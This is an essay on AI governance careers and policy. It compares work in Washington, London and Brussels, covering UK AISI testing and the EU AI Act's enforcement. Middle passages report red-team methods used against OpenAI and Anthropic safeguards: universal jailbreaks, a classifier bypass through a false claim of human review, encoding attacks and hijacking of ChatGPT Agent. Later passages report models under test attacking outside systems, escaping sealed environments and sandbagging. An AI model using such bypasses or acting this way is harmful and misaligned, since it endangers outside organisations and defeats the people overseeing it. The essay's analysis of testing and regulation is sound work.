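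Even someone who accepts all these assumptions has little reason to prefer regulating AI from Washington. American safety rules would also bind American companies more tightly than Chinese ones, wherever those companies sold their products. The objection supports one kind of US work, on chip controls, and may also support European work on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Commons committee warns that these models are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released.

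### How Europe's importance depends on the course of AI

Several of these disagreements are about how AI will develop. MathiasKB (2022), in *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, made this explicit for the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. He considered the legal scholar Anu Bradford's five conditions for the effect under two scenarios. All five held in his slow scenario, in which companies release steadily better products. Three failed in his fast scenario, in which governments and a few companies race for a sudden, decisive breakthrough.

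His fast scenario combines two separate things, the speed of progress and the involvement of governments. He accepted in the comments that this was a simplification and that a fuller analysis would try every combination. Separating a fast race between companies from a race run by states gives a more useful picture:

| Condition for EU influence | Slow, led by companies | Fast, led by companies | Run by states |
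|---|---|---|---|
| The EU wants to regulate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developers need European customers | Yes | Yes, until one expects a decisive lead | No |
| EU institutions can act | Yes | Mainly with powers they already have | Barely, because security is a national matter |
| Developers cannot escape by moving | Mostly | Doubtful | No |
| One version for every market is cheapest | Often | Often, for released products | Irrelevant to a secret system |

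AI capabilities are currently improving fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026, it reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that in British tests the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

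On METR's trend, AI time horizons grow about tenfold a year. The EU took 32 months to go from the first draft of the AI Act (April 2021) to a political deal (December 2023). Over another 32 months, time horizons would grow about 470-fold, from 27 hours to more than six years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and success on software tasks is not the same as AGI. But a new EU law proposed today would probably govern very different systems from the ones its drafters had in mind.

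The improvement METR measured is rapid but fairly regular, so it only partly fits MathiasKB's fast scenario, in which a sudden leap makes the European market not worth the trouble. Companies are selling the results as they go, and while they need that income, they have a reason to comply with European rules. The EU can therefore keep its influence over companies even as it runs out of time to write new laws, which makes enforcing and updating the existing rules more valuable than drafting the next act.

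If this fast, company-led course continues, the greatest danger to European influence is that a developer stops needing customers. A company might keep its best model for its own research, and a regulator that waits for a product to be released would see the model late. Britain's authority over DeepMind's premises and staff could then be worth more than Europe's control over access to a much larger market, provided Parliament had passed a law allowing the government to use that authority. In a crisis lasting days or weeks, the White House would have the advantage.

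The case for working in Brussels would be much stronger if AI progress were slower. Officials would have time to correct early mistakes, and Nicolas estimates that the legal meanings they gave to words such as "robustness" could shape industry practice for 15 to 30 years. A newcomer who started in the wrong unit would also have time to move to a better one.

If governments run the race to develop AI, the EU would lose most of its influence. MathiasKB cited the EU's failure to abolish torture or achieve nuclear disarmament as evidence that its rules have little effect when other governments see vital interests at stake. Britain would keep somewhat more influence through its intelligence services and its alliance with Washington, but the United States and China would probably make the important decisions.

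A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much these expectations matter. Suppose an average Washington post does one unit of good whichever course AI takes, while an average Brussels post does 0.5 on the slow course, 0.2 on the fast one and 0.02 in a state-run race. Someone who gives these courses probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% would value the average Brussels post at 0.28. A Brussels post in the best tenth, at seven times the average, would then be worth about 2, twice as much as the average Washington post. If the same person thought a state-run race 80% likely and the other two courses 10% each, that Brussels post would be worth only 0.6, less than the average Washington post. So a European with good access to the right units might still reasonably choose Washington if they expect governments to take over the development of AI.

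## The case for research and advocacy abroad as a complement to US policy

People working on AI governance each have to choose one city, but the field can work in several, and work in London or Brussels can change the value of work in Washington. Two kinds of work are complements if each is more valuable when someone also does the other, and substitutes if each is less valuable. The case for research and advocacy abroad draws on both relationships, which lead to different advice.

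### Complements and insurance

Suppose researchers in London develop a reliable way to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Some companies will use the test voluntarily, which does some good. If a US agency later gains the power to make every American developer run it, the test will do far more good. The agency's power will also be more useful because a reliable test already exists for it to require.

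Hypothetically, the test alone might do 2 units of good, the legal power with only crude tests 3, and the two together 10. It would then make sense to do both kinds of work, because the field would achieve only 2 by sending everyone to London or 3 by sending everyone to Washington.

A European safety rule can serve as insurance for the field, because it is worth most when the effort in Washington fails. If Congress passes no safety law, the European rule may be the strictest one the leading companies face. If Congress passes a similar law, the European rule adds less, because companies would do most of what it requires anyway.

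The same forecast about Washington therefore pushes in opposite directions. Let *p* be the probability that the US government makes safety testing compulsory:

*value of the London test = 2 + 5p*

*value of the European rule = 8 − 6p*

At a probability of 25%, the rule is worth 6.5 and the test 3.25. At 75%, the rule is worth 3.5 and the test 5.75. Someone who expects deadlock in Washington should therefore prefer work that is effective abroad on its own, while someone who expects the US government to act should prefer work that Americans can adopt. Complementing US policy is a poor reason to go abroad for someone motivated mainly by despair about Congress.

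### What British testing has changed

Among foreign public bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best-documented record of changing what American AI companies do. It reports annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, puts its total government backing at £360 million. Its staff, apart from senior leaders, earn at most £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies.

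*Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's then director, Beaumont (2025), reports that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, early signs of self-replication, and "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during a test. The institute also ran a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants.

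What companies did with the test results matters more than the number of tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes one case. In May 2025, a British team began attacking the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the team unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

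The team looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get many different harmful requests past the safeguards. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the team attacked again. The two sides met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response to different reports, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained the classifiers that flag dangerous content. By the end, in UK AISI's view, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms.

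According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic also patched a flaw that had let government testers get past its classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. Another attack, which disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them, led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing the single weakness.

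It is harder to tell how much UK AISI contributed to the improvements at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic thanks UK AISI and CAISI jointly, and NIST attributes the improvements at both companies to CAISI's work in partnership with UK AISI. OpenAI credits UK AISI with the biological tests and CAISI with a different discovery. The American team found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

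Companies wrote these accounts, and they have an interest in showing that their safeguards improved. Other testers might have found some of the same flaws, though few outsiders get such deep access. The fixes concern misuse of products and don't show that the institute ever changed a company's decision to train or release a model. According to The Star, the institute's researchers don't learn how companies train their top models. Even so, officials in London with no legal power over OpenAI got it to change a widely used product within months, which few think tanks could claim to have done.

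Testing can also do harm. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, the institute's AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later investigated why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attempted a software supply chain attack. It has since tightened the security of its tests but still has more to do.

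### How much British testing depends on Washington

UK AISI and its American counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models together, share research and exchange experts. Later that year, they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability.

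When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. It released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

That privileged position proved fragile. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the reason was "Because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give the institute its next model, Mythos 5.1. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second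 Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days.

The episode supports the idea that the two kinds of work are complements, but it also makes US government work look more important. An American official who persuaded the White House to keep sharing models would have protected the work of a hundred British testers, and nobody in London could have done as much for CAISI.

It also shows a weakness in British testing as insurance against the lack of a US safety law. If Congress is merely deadlocked, companies can keep working with the British testers, but a White House hostile to foreign oversight may block both American safety rules and British access. Suppose British tests are worth 8 units when the United States has no safety law. If there is a 40% chance that the White House then cuts off access, their expected value falls to 4.8 units. A legal duty such as those in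 the EU AI Act is better insurance because a company cannot simply stop cooperating, although the US government can also put pressure on the EU.

### Which side is short of people

Complementarity is a reason for the field to do both kinds of work, but it doesn't tell a particular person to go abroad. That depends on which side has too few people or too little money. In a common economic model of complements, the joint output of London and Washington is proportional to *L<sup>a</sup>W<sup>b</sup>*, where *L* and *W* are the resources on each side and *a* and *b* measure how much each side matters. Then:

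*value of one more dollar in London ÷ value of one more dollar in Washington = (a ÷ b) × (W ÷ L)*

For government testing, CAISI's budget is about $10 million a year and UK AISI's is about $88 million (£66 million). If testing in London and Washington matters equally, an extra dollar in London does about a ninth as much good as one in Washington, so London's testing would have to matter roughly nine times as much to make up the difference.

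Budgets are a crude measure, since CAISI can also draw on experts elsewhere in the US government. But they still give an American tester who could work in either place a fairly clear reason to choose CAISI when it is hiring, and its success with ChatGPT Agent suggests that a small team there can achieve a lot. This reasoning doesn't apply to the many British researchers who can't work at CAISI because of citizenship rules.

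### Tools and shared evidence

Americans can use some British work without anyone's permission. UK AISI released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, as open source in April 2024. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. The White House could stop companies from sharing a new model with the UK, but American evaluators would still have the software.

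Inspect is also the closest real equivalent to the hypothetical test for biological weapons. If Congress gave a US agency the power to require tests, the agency could build on software that evaluators already know. In May 2026, The Star reported that the Trump administration was considering vetting models under rules that resembled the British approach. American officials may not have copied it, since any government that tests models will do some of the same things. Still, an official designing such a scheme could learn from a British body with more than two years of experience.

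The International AI Safety Report gives officials a shared summary of the science on AI progress and risks, including where experts disagree. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. UK AISI coordinated the interim edition, published in May 2024, and a full edition followed in January 2025.

A congressional aide with a dozen other subjects to cover cannot read the technical literature on AI. She can use the report to check whether a company's claim about risk is widely accepted or disputed, and she can cite it without relying on a lobbyist or a campaign group. Work outside the United States could plausibly improve American decisions in this way. But if she changes one question for a hearing after reading the report, probably nobody will record it. The report's effect on US policy could be considerable or close to nothing, and counting readers or citations would not show which.

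### Research for American officials

Researchers abroad can work directly on US policy questions. GovAI, based mainly in London, spent $11.9 million in 2025 and grew its research team from 11 to 17 people. Its researchers studied how the US Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs, a task set by the White House's AI Action Plan. They also studied policies to promote American AI exports.

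Another GovAI project compared the cost of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States with one in the United Arab Emirates and found that total costs were about the same. The researcher concluded that American companies' interest in the Emirates might have more to do with subsidies or business opportunities than with cheaper construction. An official deciding whether to allow large chip exports to the Gulf could use that finding regardless of where the researcher lived.

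GovAI discussed these subjects with US policymakers, but its account of those discussions does not identify a bill or rule whose text changed as a result. Its clearest contribution to a regulatory text is in Europe, where GovAI's Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. The code sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act, and it may also influence American state law.

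Some practitioners doubt that long papers have much influence in Washington. One expert told 80,000 Hours, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." The expert thinks policy is mostly about relationships, and that advocates need a two-page summary or a short pitch more than a long report. This is one person's opinion, and the expert concedes that a paper can help someone get a meeting and that a few staff may read all 50 pages once they are working out how to implement a policy.

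Detailed research may matter most late in the process, when officials are choosing a threshold or a definition. By then they are short of time and tend to ask people they know. A researcher in London can do the analysis, but someone in Washington usually has to know which official needs it and when. The two roles are complementary, because the person in Washington is also of little use to officials without good analysis to offer.

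Employers also seem to see distance from Washington and San Francisco as a disadvantage worth reducing, though not a prohibitive one. Wildeford's 2025 list of vacancies, *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy*, included research posts at his own think tank, IAPS, which focuses on US federal policy. The posts were fully remote and open to non-Americans, but IAPS preferred people in Washington or San Francisco. GovAI has been building up its presence in Washington, and UK AISI announced an office in San Francisco in 2024, close to the companies whose models it tests.

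The need for local presence varies with the work:

| Work | What makes it useful to Americans | Can someone do it from abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Software for testing models | Free code and good documentation | Yes |
| Estimates of costs and risks | Sound data and a short summary | Yes, with a contact who can deliver it |
| Tests of unreleased models | Access from the company | Yes, while Washington tolerates it |
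| Advice on details of a rule | Knowledge of the agency and quick answers | Partly |
| Negotiating a bill | Trust and knowledge of who will vote for what | Rarely |

### Fellowships that supply people

A research organisation abroad can also influence US policy by training people who later work on it. GovAI's three-month fellowships had 74 participants in 2025 according to its director, or 81 according to its account of the programme. Applications rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, and GovAI accepted about one in 220. Alumni went on to the US Senate, UK AISI, AI companies, and American think tanks such as the Foundation for American Innovation.

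GovAI reports that about 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. For 81 fellows, that would be about 49 people. But the programme accepts one applicant in 220, so its fellows would probably have done well without it. It makes a difference only for those who would otherwise have done less useful work, and nobody has published how many there are.

The programme would gain more working time than it uses if it changed about one in 20 of the 49 careers, assuming each change leads to ten extra years of work in AI governance. Eighty-one fellows spending three months each use about 20 years of working time, and GovAI's training team of four adds another four years. Changing one in 20 careers seems achievable, even without counting the research that fellows produce. The estimate leaves out the time of the researchers who supervise fellows, and it counts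 a year in a think tank as equal to a year in the Senate.

London is not obviously the best place to train people for American posts. The Horizon Fellowship in Washington places fellows directly in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for one or two years. In 2025 it paid $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, and Wildeford gave its placement rate as 100%. Applicants already had to be eligible to work in the United States. For those who qualify, the fellowship is a much shorter route to an American post than a research fellowship in Britain.

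GovAI has moved in the same direction. It ran its first Washington fellowship in October 2025 and planned a larger one for summer 2026, followed by a part-time course for congressional and executive branch staff that autumn. Those staff already work in the US government, so the course's impact would depend mainly on whether it changes what they do there, rather than on their chance of getting such a job.

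### Advocacy outside the United States

Advocates try to get particular people to make a particular decision, so their record should be easier to judge than researchers'. By December 2025, the campaign group ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. A year later, the government still opposed a general law on frontier AI. Other campaigners went further in the PoliticsHome article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, which urged ministers to prepare for the possibility that even the developers of the most advanced systems cannot reliably control them.

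The prime minister's position changed. Shortly before Andy Burnham took office in 2026, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wanted the G20 to reach a deal in 2027.

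Campaigners may have helped bring this about, but there are several other explanations. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported a warning from UK AISI that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham also cited evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. The White House had also recently shown that it could cut off Britain's early access to American models. Burnham's proposal was much milder than a ban on superintelligence, and placed no new duty on any company.

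British campaigners were asking a government to create new powers that it did not want, which helps to explain the gap between support and results. American advocacy groups were asking officials to use existing powers on one company's decision when OpenAI wanted to change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated, and groups including Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI campaigned for safeguards and briefed their offices on what was at stake. The attorneys general eventually imposed several legal controls, according to 80,000 Hours.

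Brussels is closer to the American example in this respect. The AI Office already has powers, so a civil society group can make a narrow request, such as asking the Office to insist on outside testing. Such a request needs technical support, so research and advocacy work well together there.

In a survey of AI safety leaders cited by 80,000 Hours, respondents rated advocacy the most under-resourced part of AI safety relative to its importance. How much weight this deserves depends on who answered, how many there were and what they counted as advocacy. The ranking does not compare countries, since a leader who wants more lobbyists in Congress and one who wants more street protests in London could give the same answer. At most it suggests that an extra advocate is worth more than an extra researcher somewhere. Dickens's review found a similar shortage, though he was studying much the same small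 field.

Not everyone should become an advocate, even though advocates are scarce. Lawmakers have little time, and 80,000 Hours warns that a single badly run meeting can limit other groups' access or credibility. That risk may be higher for foreigners in Washington, because American officials can easily dismiss them as outsiders. They have an advantage in their own capitals, where they are not outsiders, particularly if they are constituents of the politicians they want to persuade.

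### Tracing the influence

Influence from abroad is hard to measure partly because much of it is private. The UK AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies until December 2025, when it published its first report on AI trends, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Secrecy can make testing more useful, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But it means outsiders see mostly the successes that a company or the institute chooses to announce.

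The number of steps between the work and the result also matters. When UK AISI finds a flaw, there are only two steps, because it reports the flaw to OpenAI and OpenAI fixes it. A paper on American labour statistics has to reach an official, change that official's mind, survive other agencies' objections and then improve a later decision. If each of those four steps has a 50% chance, all four succeed about 6% of the time. The chance is lower still if the author knows nobody at the agency.

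One expert told 80,000 Hours that advocates should be "laser focused" on the specific action they want from specific people. The same advice applies to researchers abroad who hope to complement US policy. If a researcher in London can name the American team that would run a new test, and has asked what format the team needs, there are far fewer steps between their work and its effect on policy than if they were writing for "policymakers" in general.

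## Does EU law change what American AI companies do?

A European safety rule can help make up for deadlock in Washington only if it changes what American companies do. For people outside Europe, it also matters whether the companies make those changes everywhere or only for European customers. When companies follow EU rules worldwide, this is called the Brussels effect, a term Anu Bradford coined in 2012.

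The Brussels effect takes two forms. Companies may apply EU rules to their whole business because that is easier than running a separate European version, or other governments may adopt similar laws. Mok's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* uses the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, as an example of both. Many multinational firms extended their European privacy practices to other regions, and many governments passed laws modelled on the GDPR.

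Companies can change their practices within months and without another government's consent. Governments take longer to copy EU law, but their laws also apply to companies that have no European customers.

### Bradford's conditions and frontier AI

Bradford's five conditions are a large market, the capacity to enforce rules, rules stricter than those elsewhere, targets that can't move to escape the rules, and a product that is cheaper to sell in one version than in several.

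Frontier companies want the European market, so they will comply with a rule as long as doing so costs less than they earn there. Documents, tests and security staff cost little compared with the billions these companies spend on training.

EU law also imposes duties on AI companies that have no equivalent in US federal law. But a duty changes little if companies already do what it requires. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities before the EU's duties began in August 2025. For these companies, much of the effect of EU law is to make voluntary commitments legally binding.

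EU rules on AI sales meet the condition that companies can't avoid them by relocating. A bank can move its traders out of Europe to avoid a rule, but an AI company can't move its European customers. If a rule applied only to training inside Europe, the company could easily avoid it by training elsewhere.

Whether a separate European version is worth making depends on what the law requires. Suppose a company earns $60 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU. If the law requires a $20 million safety test, the company only has to run it once and would have little reason to ignore the results elsewhere. But if a rule delayed a release by a month, holding the model back worldwide would postpone $5 billion of sales, compared with $1 billion in the EU alone, so the company would probably delay only the EU release.

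| What a rule requires | Can a company confine the change to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Protecting a model from theft | Hardly, because a thief could take a copy from anywhere |
| Testing before release | It can release elsewhere first, but the results are useful everywhere |
| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Yes, at the cost of maintaining a second version |
| Filtering and monitoring use | Yes, by checking where users are |
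| Reporting incidents to the EU | Yes, though any repairs may help everyone |
| Delaying or withdrawing a model | Yes, easily |

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 GovAI study by Siegmann and Anderljung, considered similar conditions while the AI Act was still a draft. It forecast that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the law, and that large American companies were particularly likely to apply the rules worldwide to systems the draft classed as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants.

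Nobody can check that part of the forecast yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. Most of them will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models, which were not in the Commission's original 2021 draft, took effect first. The 2022 study is therefore more useful as a way of thinking about frontier models than as evidence that the effect will happen.

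### What the AI Act and the Code require

Every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and give information to businesses that build on the model, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, whose failures or misuse could have a large effect across the EU. The European Commission (2025) presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic steps of computer arithmetic. It can also add models that used less. The provider of such a model must:

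- evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

The harms include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of these models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

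The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into specific steps. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework setting out which risks it will accept, tests each model against it, and sends the AI Office a report before release. The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still comply with the Act in another way.

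Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the Code (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025. Meta, the most prominent company to refuse, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The Commission promises to place more trust in signatories and warns other companies to expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. That gives companies a reason to sign, but a signature doesn't prove that a company changed anything. Companies that already did most of what the Code asks had the least to change. Refusing also carried little risk at first, since the AI Office could not fine anyone for the first year.

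### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can request documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to reduce a risk. An evaluation can include access to source code. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict sales of a model, withdraw it from the market, or recall it.

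The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring a binding request or refusing access to a model.

The largest possible fine for the company with $60 billion of revenue would be $1.8 billion. Losing the European market would cost it $12 billion of sales a year, so the power to remove a model is the bigger threat. But that power is harder to use, because European businesses would lose the model too.

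A third outcome, which may be more likely than either, is that a company offers commitments to deal with a risk and the Commission makes them legally binding, which it can do without fining anyone. EU competition officials already settle cases this way. A commitment to improve security or testing could benefit people everywhere, because companies usually run security and testing centrally.

The Commission first used its powers in the last week of August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said so on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

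The Commission sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Virkkunen said that some providers did not receive the safety questions because the Commission had already been talking closely with them.

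The questions came after OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed over the summer that models under test had broken into outside organisations' systems. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to "get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents.

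In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific advisers that the Office's questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

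Such requests come before any formal investigation into whether a company has broken the law, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The October inquiry did not mean that the Commission had found either company at fault.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. By early December the Commission had announced no fine and no order to change or withdraw a model.

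The AI Office sent its first requests after three weeks, which is quick by the standards of EU regulation. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect but fined nobody in the first year. An American company must now answer the EU's questions about security, while CAISI can only ask it to answer them voluntarily.

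Answering the AI Office's questions may not make a company's practices safer. The company may discover a weakness while gathering documents and fix it before replying, or it may have its lawyers answer without involving its engineers. Someone outside the AI Office would find it hard to tell which had happened.

### Does the Act cover a model before release?

The incidents involved models that were still being tested, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. If the exemption covers everything that happens during a test, the AI Office has little power over some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

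Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, identifies two difficulties for the Commission. The exemption applies to testing before release, and the duty to report serious incidents is tied to market access. On this reading, a company would not have to report an attack by an unreleased model, however serious, though it might still have duties under other laws.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a model that attacks a real organisation is no longer in a laboratory test. But the phrase usually brings to mind a planned company trial, such as letting a small group of customers use a product. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exception applies when a model escapes an environment that its developers thought was sealed.

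Another argument that the Act applies before a model's release rests on the duties for systemic-risk models. A provider has to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and must notify the Commission while still developing it. These duties would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. A company could reply that the Act regulates providers, and that a company becomes a model's provider only when it places the model on the market.

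Using a finished model inside the company raises a related problem. A developer might give the model to 500 of its own engineers for six months before selling it. The engineers are no longer just testing it, but no customer has received it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release.

Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, interprets the testing exemption as ending when a model is first deployed, even if only inside the company. It still sees some uncertainty about whether the rules for general-purpose models apply to internal use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives some support to a broad interpretation. An exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk.

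| Stage | Do the Act's rules for frontier models apply? |
|---|---|
| Training and tests in a sealed environment | Probably not, apart from duties that begin during development |
| A test in which the model attacks outside systems | Disputed |
| Use by the developer's own staff | Uncertain, with a reasonable case that they do |
| Sale to European customers | Yes |

Virkkunen says the existing rules are adequate to deal with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Some lawmakers and lawyers are less sure and have asked whether the EU should amend the Act. Only the EU's courts can settle what the current text means, which could take years.

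The Commission can get around part of the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell other models in the EU, so the AI Office can ask how they secure and test those models. A company is unlikely to use completely different security practices for its released models and its next generation. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of its incident under the AI Act, which suggests that the company preferred to cooperate rather than immediately argue about the exemption.

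This workaround is weaker than clear authority over unreleased models. The Office can discover that a company's testing environment is poor, but may be unable to stop a particular test. The uncertainty strengthens the earlier argument for US work, since Congress could regulate every stage of development. It also makes a good legal officer in Brussels more valuable, since a careful argument could extend the Act's reach in disputed cases.

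### Worldwide changes and European delays

The clearest signs of EU law affecting American AI products are delays and missing features in Europe. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, two months after releasing it in most of the world. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-reading models from the EU, and Apple postponed its AI features for iPhones there.

These cases show that American companies are willing to treat Europe as a separate market when a rule affects release dates or features. None of them shows the AI Act making frontier AI safer worldwide, because the companies were mainly worried about privacy or competition law and changed their plans only for Europe.

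Worldwide changes are harder to find. The signatories' safety frameworks apply to their models everywhere, but the main ones existed before the Code. The Code may have made them more detailed or harder to weaken, but no one has published a study that separates its effect from what the companies already planned to do. It will also be hard to attribute changes made after the summer's incidents to the EU, because a company whose model has attacked another business has plenty of reasons to improve its security even without a letter from the EU.

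The training-data summaries are a partial exception. The Act requires companies to publish them, so EU law can give Americans information about American products. However, Euractiv found that many developers had published only basic information or none at all, which is why some of the August requests concerned copyright.

So far, UK AISI has a better-documented record of changing American models than the EU's AI Office does. Companies have published no comparable account of fixes made for the AI Office, although it, unlike UK AISI, can fine them.

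The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, which has had its powers for only four months. Companies also have less reason to publicise a regulator's criticisms than a successful partnership. The Office held technical discussions with providers for a year before it could fine them, and these may have changed how companies assess risk, but they were private.

Researchers could eventually measure the Code's effect by comparing Meta, which did not sign the safety chapter, with the companies that did. If the signatories improve their testing faster, that would be some evidence that the Code matters, though not conclusive, because Meta also differs from them in its products and its attitude to regulation. Stronger evidence would be a binding commitment with a date, followed by a change that a company applies to users everywhere.

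There are theoretical reasons to expect EU law to affect American AI companies' security and testing worldwide, but so far most documented cases concern only Europe. Someone considering a job at the AI Office should count a possible worldwide effect as a large part of the job's value, but discount it heavily because no example has been confirmed.

### Whether the AI Office can enforce the rules

A regulator needs enough expertise to know when a company's answer is incomplete. Agence Europe reported that most of the 40 or so people in the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and has support from the EU's cybersecurity agency.

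That is still a small group to supervise the world's leading AI companies. Christoph points out that the officials who enforced the Digital Services Act had years of experience with competition cases and more colleagues to call on. He also cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the safety unit is the right basis for comparison, it would have to grow fourfold to reach that number.

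The Office's workload is growing too. Besides the rules for models, it now enforces rules for AI products whose provider also made the underlying model. A specialist hired to examine dangerous capabilities could end up spending time on chatbots that fail to identify themselves as AI.

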